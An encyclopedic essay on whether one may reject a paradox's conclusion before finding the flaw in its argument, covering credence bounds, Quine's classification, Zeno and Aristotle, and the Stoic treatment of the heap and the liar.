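# Rejecting a paradoxical conclusion before the flaw in its argument is found

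## What it means to reject an argument without solving it

A paradox is an argument whose premises and steps look right but whose conclusion looks unacceptable. Philosophers have collected such arguments since the fifth century BC, when Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. Most people disbelieve a paradox's conclusion straight away, but explaining what is wrong with the argument can take much longer. It took more than two thousand years in Zeno's case, and some ancient paradoxes still have no explanation that most specialists accept. Philosophers disagree about whether people are entitled to their disbelief in the meantime. The same question now arises over arguments about the future of artificial intelligence that strike many people as absurd but that no critic has decisively answered.

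A small case is enough to show how disbelief and explanation come apart. Suppose that you bought a raw steak yesterday, and that today you cooked it and ate it. The following argument comes from the medieval logician John Buridan, by way of *Some Paradoxes, Easy and Hard*:

1. The thing you ate today is the same thing that you bought at the shop yesterday.
2. The thing you bought at the shop was raw meat.
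3. Therefore, you ate raw meat today.

Nobody accepts line 3, but few people can say on the spot where the argument goes wrong. Buridan considered two replies. On the one he preferred, line 1 is false, because yesterday you bought the meat together with its rawness and today you ate the meat without the rawness. On the other, lines 1 and 2 are true but line 3 does not follow, because "raw" in line 2 covers things that are or used to be raw, while "raw" in line 3 covers only things that are raw at the time. You may well find it hard to choose between these replies, but the choice makes no difference to what you believe about your lunch. You think line 3 is false because you remember cooking the steak, and that memory does not depend on the argument.

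A person can respond to such an argument in four ways. She can accept the conclusion, which philosophers call biting the bullet when most people find the conclusion absurd. She can suspend judgement, believing neither the conclusion nor its negation. She can reject the conclusion, which means believing it false. Or she can diagnose the argument by saying which premise or step fails and why it looked right. A diagnosis only takes away one reason for believing the conclusion, so it leaves her attitude to the conclusion open. As the American logician Quine pointed out in *The Ways of Paradox* (1976), fallacies can lead to true conclusions as well as false ones.

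A person can therefore diagnose an argument or reject it without doing both. Rejecting an argument without diagnosing it has a poor reputation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* describes people who, on first meeting the sentence "This sentence is false", refuse to reason about it any further, and calls their reaction weak because it provides no useful diagnosis. That complaint is fair against anyone trying to explain truth, but it is less clear that it applies to someone who only wants to know whether to believe the conclusion.

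An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A sound argument therefore has a true conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to hold that the argument is unsound, because either a premise is false or a step fails. They can know this without having examined the argument, but they don't yet know where the error is.

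People can also reject a conclusion more or less strongly. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, argued that sorting people into those who believe, those who disbelieve and those who do neither hides too much. For example, two sailors may both believe that there will be no storm, but one is virtually certain and takes out his boat, while the other thinks calm weather only a little more likely than not and stays ashore. Disbelief varies in the same way. Its strength can be expressed as a credence, which is a degree of belief given as a probability from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Two people who give a startling conclusion credences of 0.3 and 0.001 both reject it, but the first has far more reason to take precautions in case it is true.

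### Paradox as a matter of degree

The usual definition of a paradox is Mark Sainsbury's: "an apparently unacceptable conclusion derived by apparently acceptable reasoning from apparently acceptable premises". Lycan (2010), in *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, more simply defined a paradox as an inconsistent set of propositions, each very plausible. This definition can also handle arguments with doubtful steps, because Lycan adds the principle behind each step to the set as a further proposition. In the steak argument, the added proposition would be "If lines 1 and 2 are true, then today you ate raw meat". Buridan's second reply then becomes a denial of that proposition.

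Lycan preferred sets because, he argued, an argument has no built-in direction. If an argument is valid, its premises and the negation of its conclusion cannot all be true, but knowing this isn't enough to decide which of them to give up. Someone who is sure of the premises can infer the conclusion, while someone who is surer that the conclusion is false can infer that at least one premise is false. Both reason validly, and they differ in how plausible they found each proposition to begin with.

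This is why Lycan took being paradoxical to be a matter of degree. The degree depends on how much less plausible the weakest member of the set is than the others, and on how plausible the members are on average. A set with one obviously weak member is easy to resolve, while the hardest paradoxes are sets whose members are all highly plausible, and about equally so. Lycan's measure does not single out a very common situation in which the denial of the conclusion is far more plausible than any premise, but the premises are about equally plausible. People in that situation know to keep the denial but don't know which premise to give up. Most of those who have rejected a paradoxical conclusion without finding the flaw in its argument took themselves to be in this situation.

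### Quine's three classes

In Quine's classification of paradoxes, a veridical paradox has a surprising conclusion that is true. Frederic, in *The Pirates of Penzance*, has reached the age of 21 after only five birthdays, which sounds impossible but is true because he was born on 29 February. Quine's other example is a village barber who shaves all and only those men in the village who do not shave themselves. Such a barber would shave himself if and only if he did not, so no village contains one.

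In a falsidical paradox, the conclusion is false and the argument contains a fallacy. Quine's example comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Let x = 1. Then x² = x, so x² − 1 = x − 1. Dividing both sides by x − 1 gives x + 1 = 1. Since x = 1, this means 2 = 1. The fallacy is dividing by x − 1, which is 0.

Quine used the name antinomy only for an argument that "produces a self-contradiction by accepted ways of reasoning". Kurt Grelling devised one in 1908. Some adjectives are true of themselves: "short" is short. Others, such as "long", are not, and Grelling called these heterological. Is "heterological" itself heterological? If it is, it is true of itself, and so it is not heterological. If it is not, it is not true of itself, and so it is heterological. The barber paradox can be resolved by concluding that the barber does not exist. Grelling's argument has no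 such assumption to reject. It uses only a definition and the principle that an adjective is true of a thing exactly when the thing is as the adjective describes it. Quine concluded that people must abandon or restrict that principle, though it seems only to state what "true of" means.

An argument can change class as knowledge grows. Quine counted Zeno's race between Achilles and the tortoise as an antinomy for Zeno's contemporaries but as falsidical for modern readers, who know that infinitely many intervals of time can add up to a finite one. Lycan objected to the whole scheme, arguing that anyone who calls a paradox veridical assumes that their own way of resolving it is correct, and that two theorists who find different propositions plausible will classify the same argument differently.

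The objection matters a good deal for rejection, because someone who finds a conclusion absurd and cannot fault the argument does not yet know whether the paradox is falsidical or veridical. If it is veridical, the conclusion is true and she is wrong to reject it. People have made this mistake with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door that has no prize behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts that when Marilyn vos Savant wrote in *Parade* magazine in 1990 that contestants should switch, many readers, including scholars, scolded her, though she was right. (The encyclopedia does not call the problem a paradox, since experts have always agreed on the solution.) Her critics had nothing comparable to the memory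 of cooking a steak, because their conviction that switching makes no difference itself rested on faulty reasoning about probability.

### Diagnosis and prevention

De Morgan's proof that 2 = 1 is easy to diagnose. It fails because it divides by 0, and that step looked right because dividing both sides of an equation by the same quantity is harmless in every other case. A teacher could also block the proof by forbidding her pupils to divide by any expression containing x, but they would lose a good deal of sound algebra and would not learn what had gone wrong.

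In *The Semantic Paradoxes* (1979), Charles Chihara called the two tasks the "diagnostic problem" and the "preventative problem" of a paradox, terms Čulina quotes in a later paper on truth. A rule or formal system solves the preventative problem if it blocks the paradox, whether or not it explains the paradox.

Quine's own treatment of Grelling's antinomy prevents the contradiction in this way. Following work by Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski, he attached a number to every use of "true" and "true of", and ruled that such a word applies only to expressions in which all the numbers are lower than its own. It is then meaningless to ask whether "not true₀ of self" is true₀ of itself, so the contradiction does not arise. One can still ask whether it is true₁ of itself, and the answer is no, without contradiction. Quine called the available remedies desperate, and each of them "an artificial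 departure from natural and established usage".

Russell's paradox is a second example, from mathematics. Russell found in 1901 that the class of all classes that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. The faulty assumption, that for every condition there is a class of exactly the things that meet it, is easy to identify. It is harder to say which conditions do determine classes. In 1908 Russell and Ernst Zermelo each published very different answers, and logicians have since added others. Russell's system and Zermelo's both avoid the contradiction, so avoiding it is not enough to show which of them, if either, gives the right account of what classes there are.

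The line between preventing a paradox and explaining it may move with time. Quine suggested that numbered truth words might one day seem as natural as convergent series seem now, and that the modern theory of infinite sums would have looked just as artificial to Zeno. He may be right about future readers, but that possibility gives present readers no reason to treat a working prevention as an explanation.

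### What rejection costs the premises

Rejecting the conclusion of a valid argument has a price, and elementary probability theory fixes it. Write P(X) for a person's credence in X, and call 1 − P(X) her doubt about X. For a valid argument with conclusion C and premises P1, P2 and so on,

1 − P(C) ≤ Σ(1 − P(Pi)),

where Σ is an instruction to add up the doubts about all the premises. The doubt about the conclusion, in other words, cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966.

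If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. So the probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false, which can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Edgington illustrated this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7, and the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.3, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2.

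If a valid argument has three premises, each held with credence 0.95, the doubts of 0.05 add up to 0.15, so credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.85. It may deserve to be higher, because the conclusion may be true for reasons unrelated to the argument. No higher minimum can be proved in general, because if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities gives the conclusion exactly 0.85. This happens when no two premises can be false together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is slightly higher, at about 0.857.

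This applies only to valid arguments. In Edgington's example, a person thinks it 90% likely that Mary will score higher than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will score higher than Sue. That person must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will score higher than Sue. The constraint does not hold for a tennis tournament, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. So a person who rejects a conclusion but keeps every premise must say that the argument is invalid, as in the tennis case. If she is unsure whether it is invalid, she can follow Lycan and add the doubtful step as a premise, with its own degree of doubt.

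The inequality also limits how confident someone can be in the premises if she doubts the conclusion. Suppose that she gives the conclusion of a valid three-premise argument a credence of only 0.05. Her doubt about it is 0.95, so her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 0.95, and she must hold at least one premise at about 0.68 or lower. She may put nearly all the doubt on one premise or spread it evenly over the three, and she may have no idea which is right. She can therefore coherently reject the conclusion without finding the flaw, provided that she lowers her confidence in the premises taken together. The minimum total doubt is the same however many premises there are, so each premise can take a smaller share of it in a longer argument.

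Some philosophers have used this arithmetic to criticize the definition of paradox. Cowie, in *What are Paradoxes?*, observed that if two equally plausible premises entail a known falsehood, neither can have a probability above 0.5, which is too low to count as "very plausible". He granted that the difficulty fades with four or more premises. Brock and Glasgow (2022), in *The paradox paradox*, took a paradox to be an inconsistent set of which a rational person may find any proper subset jointly plausible, even while knowing that the whole set is inconsistent. If she gives all the members but one a joint credence above 0.5, her credence in the remaining one must be below 0.5, because the others entail that it is false. The definition therefore implies that there are no paradoxes, although there plainly are some. Greenstein (2023), in *The Paradox Paradox Non-Paradox and Conjunction Fallacy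 Non-Fallacy*, avoided this result by allowing a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, which means giving up a theorem of standard probability theory.

Sainsbury's definition of a paradox requires only that the premises be "apparently" acceptable, and a premise can still look right to someone who no longer believes it. People who reject a conclusion without finding the flaw in its argument are usually in this position. They trust the premises less as a group, though each one still seems right on its own.

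### The cases and their dates

The time people have spent rejecting an argument without solving it varies widely. The heap and the liar are the oldest open cases. *Semantics of the Liar Paradox* (2025) dates the Greek logician Eubulides' version of the liar to the fourth century BC, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* follows the discussion through Aristotle, Cicero and the medieval logicians to current research.

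The surprise examination is a much newer puzzle, dating from the 1940s, although historians have found similar reasoning in German folktales from as early as 1756. A teacher announces a test for next week, on a day that the students will not be able to know in advance. A student argues that no such test is possible, eliminating the last day first and working backwards. The first published reply, by D. J. O'Connor, appeared in 1948. Decades later, people who reject the student's conclusion have still not agreed on his mistake.

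| Argument | Conclusion | Posed | Is a diagnosis agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno's arguments against motion | Nothing moves | Fifth century BC | On the mathematics, yes; philosophers still dispute parts |
| The liar | One sentence is both true and false | Fourth century BC | No |
| The heap (sorites) | A single stone is a heap | Fourth century BC | No |
| Anselm's proof, with Gaunilo's parody of it | God exists; in the parody, a perfect island exists | About 1078 | No |
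| The surprise examination | A teacher cannot give a surprise test that she has announced | 1940s | No |
| Backward induction in repeated games | Rational players who know which round is the last never cooperate | 1957 | No |
| David Lewis's case for modal realism | Other possible worlds are as real as this one | 1973 | No |
| Arguments about advanced AI | Various | From 2014 | Not for most of them |

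## Zeno's arguments against motion and Aristotle's demand for a solution (450 to 322 BC)

Zeno's arguments against motion are the oldest of these cases, and the first sign that somebody rejected their conclusion is almost as old. Zeno lived in Elea, a Greek city in southern Italy, and was active in the mid-fifth century BC. His book is lost, so scholars rely mostly on Aristotle, who wrote about a century later and summarised each argument in a few lines before replying to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno of Elea* (2008) cautions against reading later mathematics into the arguments, since they need only everyday notions such as getting halfway or reaching the place where somebody else started.

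### The Dichotomy, the Achilles and the Arrow

In the Dichotomy, whose name means "cutting in two", a runner tries to cross a stadium. Suppose that it is 200 metres long.

1. Before the runner reaches the far end, she must reach the point halfway there, at 100 metres.
2. Before she reaches any point, she must reach the point halfway to it. So she must reach 50 metres before 100, 25 before 50, and so on without end.
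3. She must therefore reach an unlimited number of points, one after another, in a limited time.
4. Nobody can reach an unlimited number of points, one after another, in a limited time.
5. Therefore, she cannot cross the stadium. The same holds for any distance, however short, so nothing moves.

In this version, the runner cannot start. In another, she covers half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on, passing 100, 150 and 175 metres but never arriving. Sattler (2021), in *What about Plurality?*, finds both versions in Aristotle.

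The Achilles is about a race between the fastest runner of legend and a much slower one with a head start. Aristotle called the slower runner only "the slowest", and Simplicius, a commentator of the sixth century AD, identified it as a tortoise. Aristotle gave no figures, so suppose that Achilles runs at 10 metres per second, the tortoise moves at 1 metre per second, and the tortoise starts 100 metres ahead.

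1. To overtake the tortoise, Achilles must first reach the point where it started.
2. While he runs there, the tortoise moves on to a new point.
3. He must then reach the new point, and meanwhile the tortoise moves on again, and so on without end.
4. So whenever Achilles reaches a point that the tortoise has left, the tortoise is still ahead.
5. Therefore, Achilles never overtakes the tortoise.

| Stage | Achilles runs | Time for the stage | Time since the start | Tortoise's lead at the end |
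|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 10 s | 10 s | 10 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 1 s | 11 s | 1 m |
| 3 | 1 m | 0.1 s | 11.1 s | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 0.1 m | 0.01 s | 11.11 s | 0.01 m |

The lead shrinks to a tenth of its size at each stage, but no stage reduces it to zero, so there is always another stage.

The Arrow concerns what is true of an arrow in flight at a single instant, and it does not depend on dividing a distance.

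1. Whatever occupies a space exactly equal to itself is at rest.
2. At each instant of its flight, the arrow occupies a space exactly equal to itself.
3. So the arrow is at rest at each instant of its flight.
4. The time of the flight consists of nothing but instants.
5. Therefore, the arrow is at rest for the whole of its flight.

Aristotle's report of the Arrow is so compressed that scholars have questioned the Greek text and dispute what "equal" refers to (Crubellier 2021, *An Ontology for the In-Between of Motion*). Aristotle believed the argument depended on the assumption in line 4. He also reported a fourth argument, about rows of bodies passing one another, which he thought rested on an obvious mistake. Nobody now knows exactly how Zeno argued it.

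### What Zeno wanted to show

Zeno was a younger associate of Parmenides, who taught that reality is a single unchanging thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, Parmenides considered all apparent change an illusion. Zeno presumably agreed with him and offered his arguments as proofs that nothing moves.

The main evidence about Zeno's purpose is a conversation in Plato's dialogue *Parmenides*. The young Socrates suggests that Zeno's book says the same as Parmenides in different words. Zeno corrects him, explaining that people had ridiculed Parmenides by drawing absurd consequences from his doctrine, and that he wrote the book to retaliate by showing that their own belief that many things exist had even more ridiculous consequences. Jonathan Barnes, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes with approval, concluded that "Zeno mocked the mockers"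 and had no serious aim of supporting Parmenides' metaphysics. Sattler, however, holds that Zeno was supporting Parmenides. According to Halper's *Are Zeno's Paradoxes of Motion Fallacies?* (2024), she argues in a 2020 book that Zeno thought motion was beyond human knowledge rather than impossible.

The dispute is hard to settle because the evidence is poor. Plato invented the conversation, which covers Zeno's arguments against there being many things but not his arguments against motion. Aristotle reported the arguments against motion but took little interest in why Zeno made them.

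Zeno's purpose affects what a listener achieves by rejecting his conclusion. If he believed that nothing moves, a listener who believes that things move is disagreeing with him. But if he was drawing out the consequences of his critics' assumptions, he needed them to find the conclusion absurd. A critic who replied that things obviously move would be agreeing with Zeno that the conclusion is unacceptable, and would still have to decide which of her own assumptions to give up.

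### The reply by walking

The earliest known reply to Zeno may be a painting on a drinking cup from the middle of the fifth century BC, found at Falerii in Italy, which shows a hero running ahead of a large tortoise. If the painter had Zeno's Achilles paradox in mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as likely, then the tortoise was part of the story about a thousand years before Simplicius, and someone was already mocking the paradox's conclusion in Zeno's lifetime or soon after.

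A more famous reply comes from the *Vitae philosophorum*, Diogenes Laertius's collection of lives of the philosophers. When somebody said that there is no such thing as motion, Diogenes the Cynic, a philosopher who despised theorising, got up and walked about. The anecdote does not name Zeno, and Diogenes can hardly have been answering him in person, since another story in the collection has Diogenes brought before Philip of Macedon after the battle of Chaeronea in 338 BC, about a century after Zeno was at work.

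Walking disproves the claim that nothing moves, as long as the onlookers trust their eyes. If Diogenes crossed the room, something moved, so every argument that nothing moves has a false premise or a bad step. An Eleatic (a follower of Parmenides) would not have accepted that the onlookers should trust their eyes. He already knew that people seem to walk, and his doctrine held that all such appearances are deceptive, so one more appearance of walking was no evidence against it.

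The other onlookers also learned nothing new, since they had seen people walking every day. Diogenes reminded them how much they would have to give up if they accepted the conclusion. They could then compare their confidence that a man had just crossed the room with their confidence in, say, line 4 of the Dichotomy, a general claim about unlimited numbers of tasks. Most people are surer that the man crossed the room. That gives them a reason to think that something in the argument is wrong, though it doesn't show that line 4 is the false one.

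The Eleatic defence also leaves one change unexplained. The onlookers saw Diogenes sitting and then saw him walking. Even if both sights were illusions, one followed the other, so what the onlookers saw changed. Parmenides denied change of every kind, so he would have had to explain away this change too. Someone who denied only movement from place to place would escape the objection, because he could accept that appearances change while everything stays where it is.

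Walking is a much weaker reply to Zeno if he was arguing from his critics' assumptions. They already believed in motion, and their difficulty was that some of their other beliefs seemed to rule it out.

Some Greeks apparently used Zeno's conclusion that motion is impossible in other arguments. Aristotle mentions that someone might cite it to deny that a walk after dinner is good for you. As Halper explains, Aristotle objected that this is not a medical argument because it is too general. It counts equally against every other movement, so it cannot help anyone choose between a walk and a rest.

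### Aristotle's two answers

Aristotle defined nature as a principle of motion and change, so if motion were impossible, there would be no nature for his science to study. According to Crubellier, Aristotle refused to accept the burden of proof against Parmenides, but he thought a natural philosopher had to solve Zeno's difficulties in detail.

In *Physics* VI, Aristotle replied to the Dichotomy by distinguishing two senses of "infinite". A distance is infinite in extent if it goes on for ever, and infinite in division if it can be divided for ever. Nobody can cover a distance of infinite extent in a finite time, but the stadium is infinite only in division, and so is the time the runner takes. If she crosses the 200 metres in 40 seconds at a steady speed, she reaches 100 metres after 20 seconds, 50 metres after 10 and 25 metres after 5. However finely Zeno divides the distance, the time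 divides in the same way, so she has a part of the time in which to cover each part of the distance. Line 4 is therefore false if "a limited time" means a time of limited length.

Aristotle thought that the same answer solved the Achilles. He added that a runner in the lead is not overtaken while he leads, but is still overtaken if one grants that his pursuer covers the finite distance required. This is true, but the Dichotomy casts doubt on whether anyone can cover a finite distance, so the remark works only if the answer to the Dichotomy does. Against the Arrow, he denied line 4, arguing that instants do not add up to a stretch of time, just as points do not add up to a line. As Sattler points out, he also had a reason to deny line 1. A thing rests if it is in the same place at two different times, and it moves if it is in different places, so at a single instant the arrow is neither resting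 nor moving.

Two books later, in *Physics* VIII, Aristotle called his first answer "adequate as a reply to the questioner" but inadequate as an account of the facts. The questioner had asked how anyone can get through infinitely many distances in a finite time, and Aristotle had answered that the time has infinitely many parts too. But the same problem arises for the time alone. Before the 40 seconds can pass, 20 seconds must pass, and before that 10, and before that 5, and so on without end. How can an unlimited number of periods go by? The first answer matched the parts of the distance with parts of the time, but there is nothing else to match the parts of the time with. It explained why the runner doesn't run out of time, but not how anything gets through an infinite series at all.

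His second answer was that the infinitely many parts exist only potentially. A point on the runner's path divides it into two actual parts only if she stops there and sets off again. She then uses the point twice, as the end of the first run and the beginning of the second. If she runs straight through, she is at the point for an instant but neither arrives there nor departs, and her run remains a single motion. Her path has infinitely many halves only in the sense that she could have stopped at any of the points. Cohoe's *Why Continuous Motions Cannot Be Composed of Sub-motions* takes Aristotle to deny a crucial assumption of the Dichotomy, that every motion is made up of smaller motions.

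Aristotle used the same distinction against people who argued that a man could count each half as he came to it, and would then have counted to infinity by the end of the run, which everyone agrees is impossible. Aristotle replied that counting the halves, like stopping between them, treats each dividing point as two points. He concluded that it is possible to pass through infinitely many parts if they are potential, but not if they are actual.

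This answer goes deeper than the first, but it depends on a theory of potential existence that Zeno's critics had never heard of and that a reader may doubt. The runner passes the 100-metre mark whether or not she stops there, so it is not obvious why she would have to stop for the first half of her run to be an actual part of it. Modern treatments use limits and measure, and do not need the distinction between potential and actual parts.

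Aristotle still believed that runners cross stadiums after he found his first answer to Zeno inadequate and changed it, so his confidence cannot have depended on that answer. He always had some explanation of Zeno's error, so he is not a clear example of someone who rejects a conclusion without being able to say what is wrong with the argument, but he also wrote about people who are in that position.

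### What counts as solving an argument

The *Sophistical Refutations* is Aristotle's treatise on deceptive arguments and how to deal with them. In one example, you know a man called Coriscus, but you do not know who the man coming towards you is. That man is Coriscus, so the conclusion is that you both know and do not know the same man. Some people answered that this is possible, because you can know a thing in one respect and not in another. Aristotle objected that a correct solution should work for every argument with the same flaw. Another such argument is that a dog is your father because it is yours and it is a father, and distinguishing respects in which you know things does not explain what is wrong with it.

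Aristotle noted that an argument can have several faults, and that pointing out just any of them does not solve it. A person may even be able to show that a conclusion is false without being able to show what the falsity depends on. Aristotle's example was Zeno's argument against motion. He wrote in *Sophistical Refutations* 24 that even if someone proved his case against Zeno "ten thousand times over, still this is no solution of Zeno's argument". To solve it, he would have to expose the false reasoning and show what makes it false.

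Diogenes' walk is one of the ten thousand proofs, and a calculation can supply another. After t seconds Achilles has run 10t metres and the tortoise is 100 + t metres from Achilles' starting point. These distances are equal, and Achilles draws level, when t is 11 1/9. The calculation is more informative than the walk because it gives the time and the place, but by Aristotle's standard it is no more of a solution. It assumes that Achilles is still running at 11 1/9 seconds, after all the stages in the table and all the later ones, and Zeno argued that he can never get through them. Someone who has done the calculation knows that line 5 of the Achilles is false but may not know which earlier line is at fault.

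The objection about Coriscus suggests why Aristotle set the standard so high. A debater who can only deny a conclusion has no answer when the same bad reasoning leads to a conclusion that isn't obviously false. If he knows what the falsity depends on, he can recognise the same fault in other arguments. In Chihara's terms, Aristotle wanted an answer to the diagnostic problem.

Aristotle was not entirely consistent about this. In chapter 18 of the same work, he also defined a solution as an exposure of false reasoning that shows what the falsity depends on. But he then said that a properly reasoned argument with a false conclusion can be solved either by demolishing a premise or by showing that the conclusion "is not the real state of the case". In chapter 24, where he applied the definition to Zeno, he refused to count the second method as a solution. That refusal fits the definition better,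 since showing that a conclusion is false doesn't reveal what its falsity depends on.

Aristotle's ruling in both chapters is about what counts as a solution, and it doesn't forbid anyone to reject Zeno's conclusion. The man in his example has proved that conclusion false, so it would be very odd for him to suspend judgement about it.

In the *Topics*, his handbook for formal debates, Aristotle discusses an answerer who refuses to grant a general claim even though the questioner has supported it with many instances. He calls the answerer peevish if he can offer neither a counterexample nor an argument for the other side. Aristotle adds that even such an argument is not enough to justify refusing. Many arguments against accepted opinions are hard to solve, such as Zeno's argument that nobody can cross the stadium, and people should not stop asserting those opinions on that account. Halper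 infers that Aristotle's readers need not accept that motion is impossible, even if they cannot solve Zeno's argument.

Aristotle here explicitly allows us to reject a conclusion before finding the flaw in its argument, but he did not say how widely this applies. He had accepted opinions in mind, and people can accept an opinion for bad reasons. Everyone agrees that things move, but everyone can also see them moving. Vos Savant's readers shared the mistaken opinion that switching doors makes no difference, and they too could not find a flaw in the argument against it.

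## Stoics and sceptics on the heap and the liar (350 BC to AD 200)

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the late third century BC, is a clearer example than Aristotle of someone who rejected a conclusion without finding the flaw in the argument for it. He did this with the heap and the liar, two paradoxes that later writers credited to Eubulides.

### The heap as a game of questions

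Philosophers now usually present the heap, or sorites (from the Greek word for a heap), as an argument with premises and a conclusion. In Chrysippus's time it was typically a game between a questioner and an answerer, as Bobzien explains in *Chrysippus and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness* (2002). The questioner asks whether one grain of wheat makes a heap, then whether two grains do, then three, and so on. The answerer may say only "yes" or "no". He begins with "no" and can then lose in two ways. If he changes to "yes" at, say, 100 grains, he implies that adding one grain to 99 turns them into a heap, which the questioner calls absurd. If he never changes, he must eventually deny that 10,000 grains make a heap, which is also absurd.

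The same reasoning can be written out as an argument:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, two grains do not. If two do not, three do not. And so on, up to 10,000.
3. Therefore, 10,000 grains do not make a heap.

The questioner can also start with a heap and take grains away until the answerer has to call a single grain a heap. Cicero pointed out in *Academica*, a dialogue about whether knowledge is possible, that the questioner can ask the same sort of questions about rich and poor, famous and obscure, or long and short, and that nobody knows at what point to change their answer.

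Arithmetic shows why the faulty step is so hard to find. Line 2 contains 9,999 steps. The doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the total doubt about its premises, so if someone is certain that line 1 is true and line 3 is false, her doubts about the steps must add up to at least 1. If she spreads them evenly, each step gets a doubt of about 0.0001. She can therefore be about 99.99% sure of each step and still be certain that they are not all true.

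### Why the heap was a threat to the Stoics

The Stoics held that every proposition is either true or false, a principle logicians now call bivalence. If this principle applies to heaps, then for every number of grains it is either true or false that that many grains make a heap. It is false for one grain and true for 10,000, so there must be a first number for which it is true. Adding the grain that brings the total to that number turns a non-heap into a heap, which the questioner calls absurd.

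The Stoics also had more to lose than other schools, because they described dialectic, their science of reasoning and discussion, as the way to tell truth from falsehood. According to a report by Diogenes Laertius that Nolan discusses in *Stoic Trichotomies*, they held that a wise man needed it to guard himself in argument "so as never to fall". An opponent who could trap a Stoic with a few questions about wheat therefore cast doubt on dialectic itself.

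Timothy Williamson argued in 1994 that Chrysippus accepted an exact boundary and thought nobody could know where it lies. Bobzien disagrees. She points out that the Stoics applied bivalence to propositions, and did not think every declarative sentence expresses one. They discussed this argument: if someone is in Athens, he is not in Megara; man is in Athens; therefore, man is not in Megara. Their answer was probably that "Man is in Athens" is about man in general and expresses no proposition, so it is neither true nor false. Chrysippus may have thought the same of "51 are few" and other unclear cases. She adds that his opponents would surely have ridiculed him if he had believed in a hidden boundary, and there is no trace of that.

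Nolan is less sure that Chrysippus gave this kind of answer. Asked whether the ultimate parts of a body are finite or infinite in number, Chrysippus answered that they are neither, apparently because he thought a body has no ultimate parts. This answer offers a third option without making an exception to bivalence. It is hard to tell whether he treated the heap the same way, because his books on it are lost. Only a sentence or two of his own and three short passages by opponents survive.

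### Chrysippus's silence and Carneades' retort

Chrysippus advised the answerer to stop answering. In Cicero's version, the questioner asks whether three is few or many and works upwards, and Chrysippus's policy is to rest a little before he gets to "many". Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, when its members were sceptics, replied that Chrysippus was welcome to snore as well as rest, but somebody would wake him up and ask whether adding one to the number at which he fell silent makes many.

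The Stoic in Cicero's dialogue is unmoved, and compares himself to a clever charioteer who pulls up his horses before he gets to the end, especially if the ground ahead is steep. Cicero, who takes Carneades' side, replies that the Stoic is being arrogant if he knows the answer and won't give it, and is no better off than a sceptic if he doesn't know. Cicero would accept obscurity as a reason to stop, but the Stoics claimed to stop before the cases became obscure. So a Stoic who answers "few" up to nine and falls silent at ten is withholding assent from something clear, though he won't allow the sceptics to withhold theirs when things are obscure.

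Bobzien suggests a reason for stopping early, though she stresses that nobody can prove it was Chrysippus's. It may be unclear where the unclear cases begin, so an answerer who waits for the first one may miss it and carry on answering. He therefore needs a margin of safety. This would also be a fair reply to Cicero, since the Stoic who falls silent at ten need not doubt that ten is few. Bobzien thinks that a Stoic sage would assent to a clear case if asked about it separately, and that he holds back only because its place in the series would hurry him on to the next case.

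Bobzien argues that Chrysippus never offered silence as a solution to the heap. If he had, Carneades' retort would defeat it. No surviving passage describes silence as a solution. Chrysippus put the word "solutions" in the titles of some of his books on other paradoxes, but not in the titles of those on the heap, and the Stoics classed both the heap and the liar as insoluble.

Falling silent was an ordinary response in debates that allowed only the answers "yes" and "no". Simplicius describes how logicians used it against a pun. The Greek word for "manly" can also mean "brave". A questioner gets the answerer to agree that a man's cloak is manly, and that what is manly is brave. When the questioner infers that the cloak is brave, the answerer falls silent, then drops the yes-or-no format to explain that the word has two meanings. Chrysippus could also fall silent when questioned about the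 heap, but no explanation of his survives, and he probably had none that satisfied him.

Silence still helps the Stoic avoid both ways of losing. If Carneades wakes him, he can stay silent through the unclear numbers and start answering again once the questioner reaches 10,000, which is plainly many. He then never gives opposite answers about neighbouring numbers, and he never calls 10,000 few. He does have to fall silent at some particular number, but that is a decision about when to speak, and it does not commit him to any difference between nine and ten. Carneades was right that a Stoic who does this has not learned where "few" ends, but the Stoic did not need to know that to be sure, as he was all along, that 10,000 is many.

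### The liar and the request for an exception

An answerer faced with the heap can retreat to the clear cases at either end, but the liar has no clear cases. Cicero gives it as "If you say that you are lying and say it truly, you lie", and asks whether this is true or false. (The end of the Latin sentence is uncertain, and editors have printed different versions.) "Lying" here means only saying something false. Suppose a man says "I am lying" and nothing else. If he speaks truly, things are as he says, so he speaks falsely. If he speaks falsely, he is doing what he says he is doing, so he speaks truly. By the Stoics' own principle he must speak either truly or falsely, so it follows that he does both.

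Cicero pressed the point by comparing two arguments:

- If you say that it is light and you speak the truth, it is light. You do say that it is light, and you speak the truth. Therefore, it is light.
- If you say that you are lying and you speak the truth, you are lying. You do say that you are lying, and you speak the truth. Therefore, you are lying.

The Stoics taught the pattern of the daylight argument as the first of their basic forms of proof. Since the argument about lying has the same pattern, Cicero held that they must accept both or admit that their science was no good. Bivalence rules out the reply that the argument about lying has a false premise because nobody who says "I am lying" speaks the truth. If the speaker does not speak the truth, he speaks falsely, and then he speaks the truth after all.

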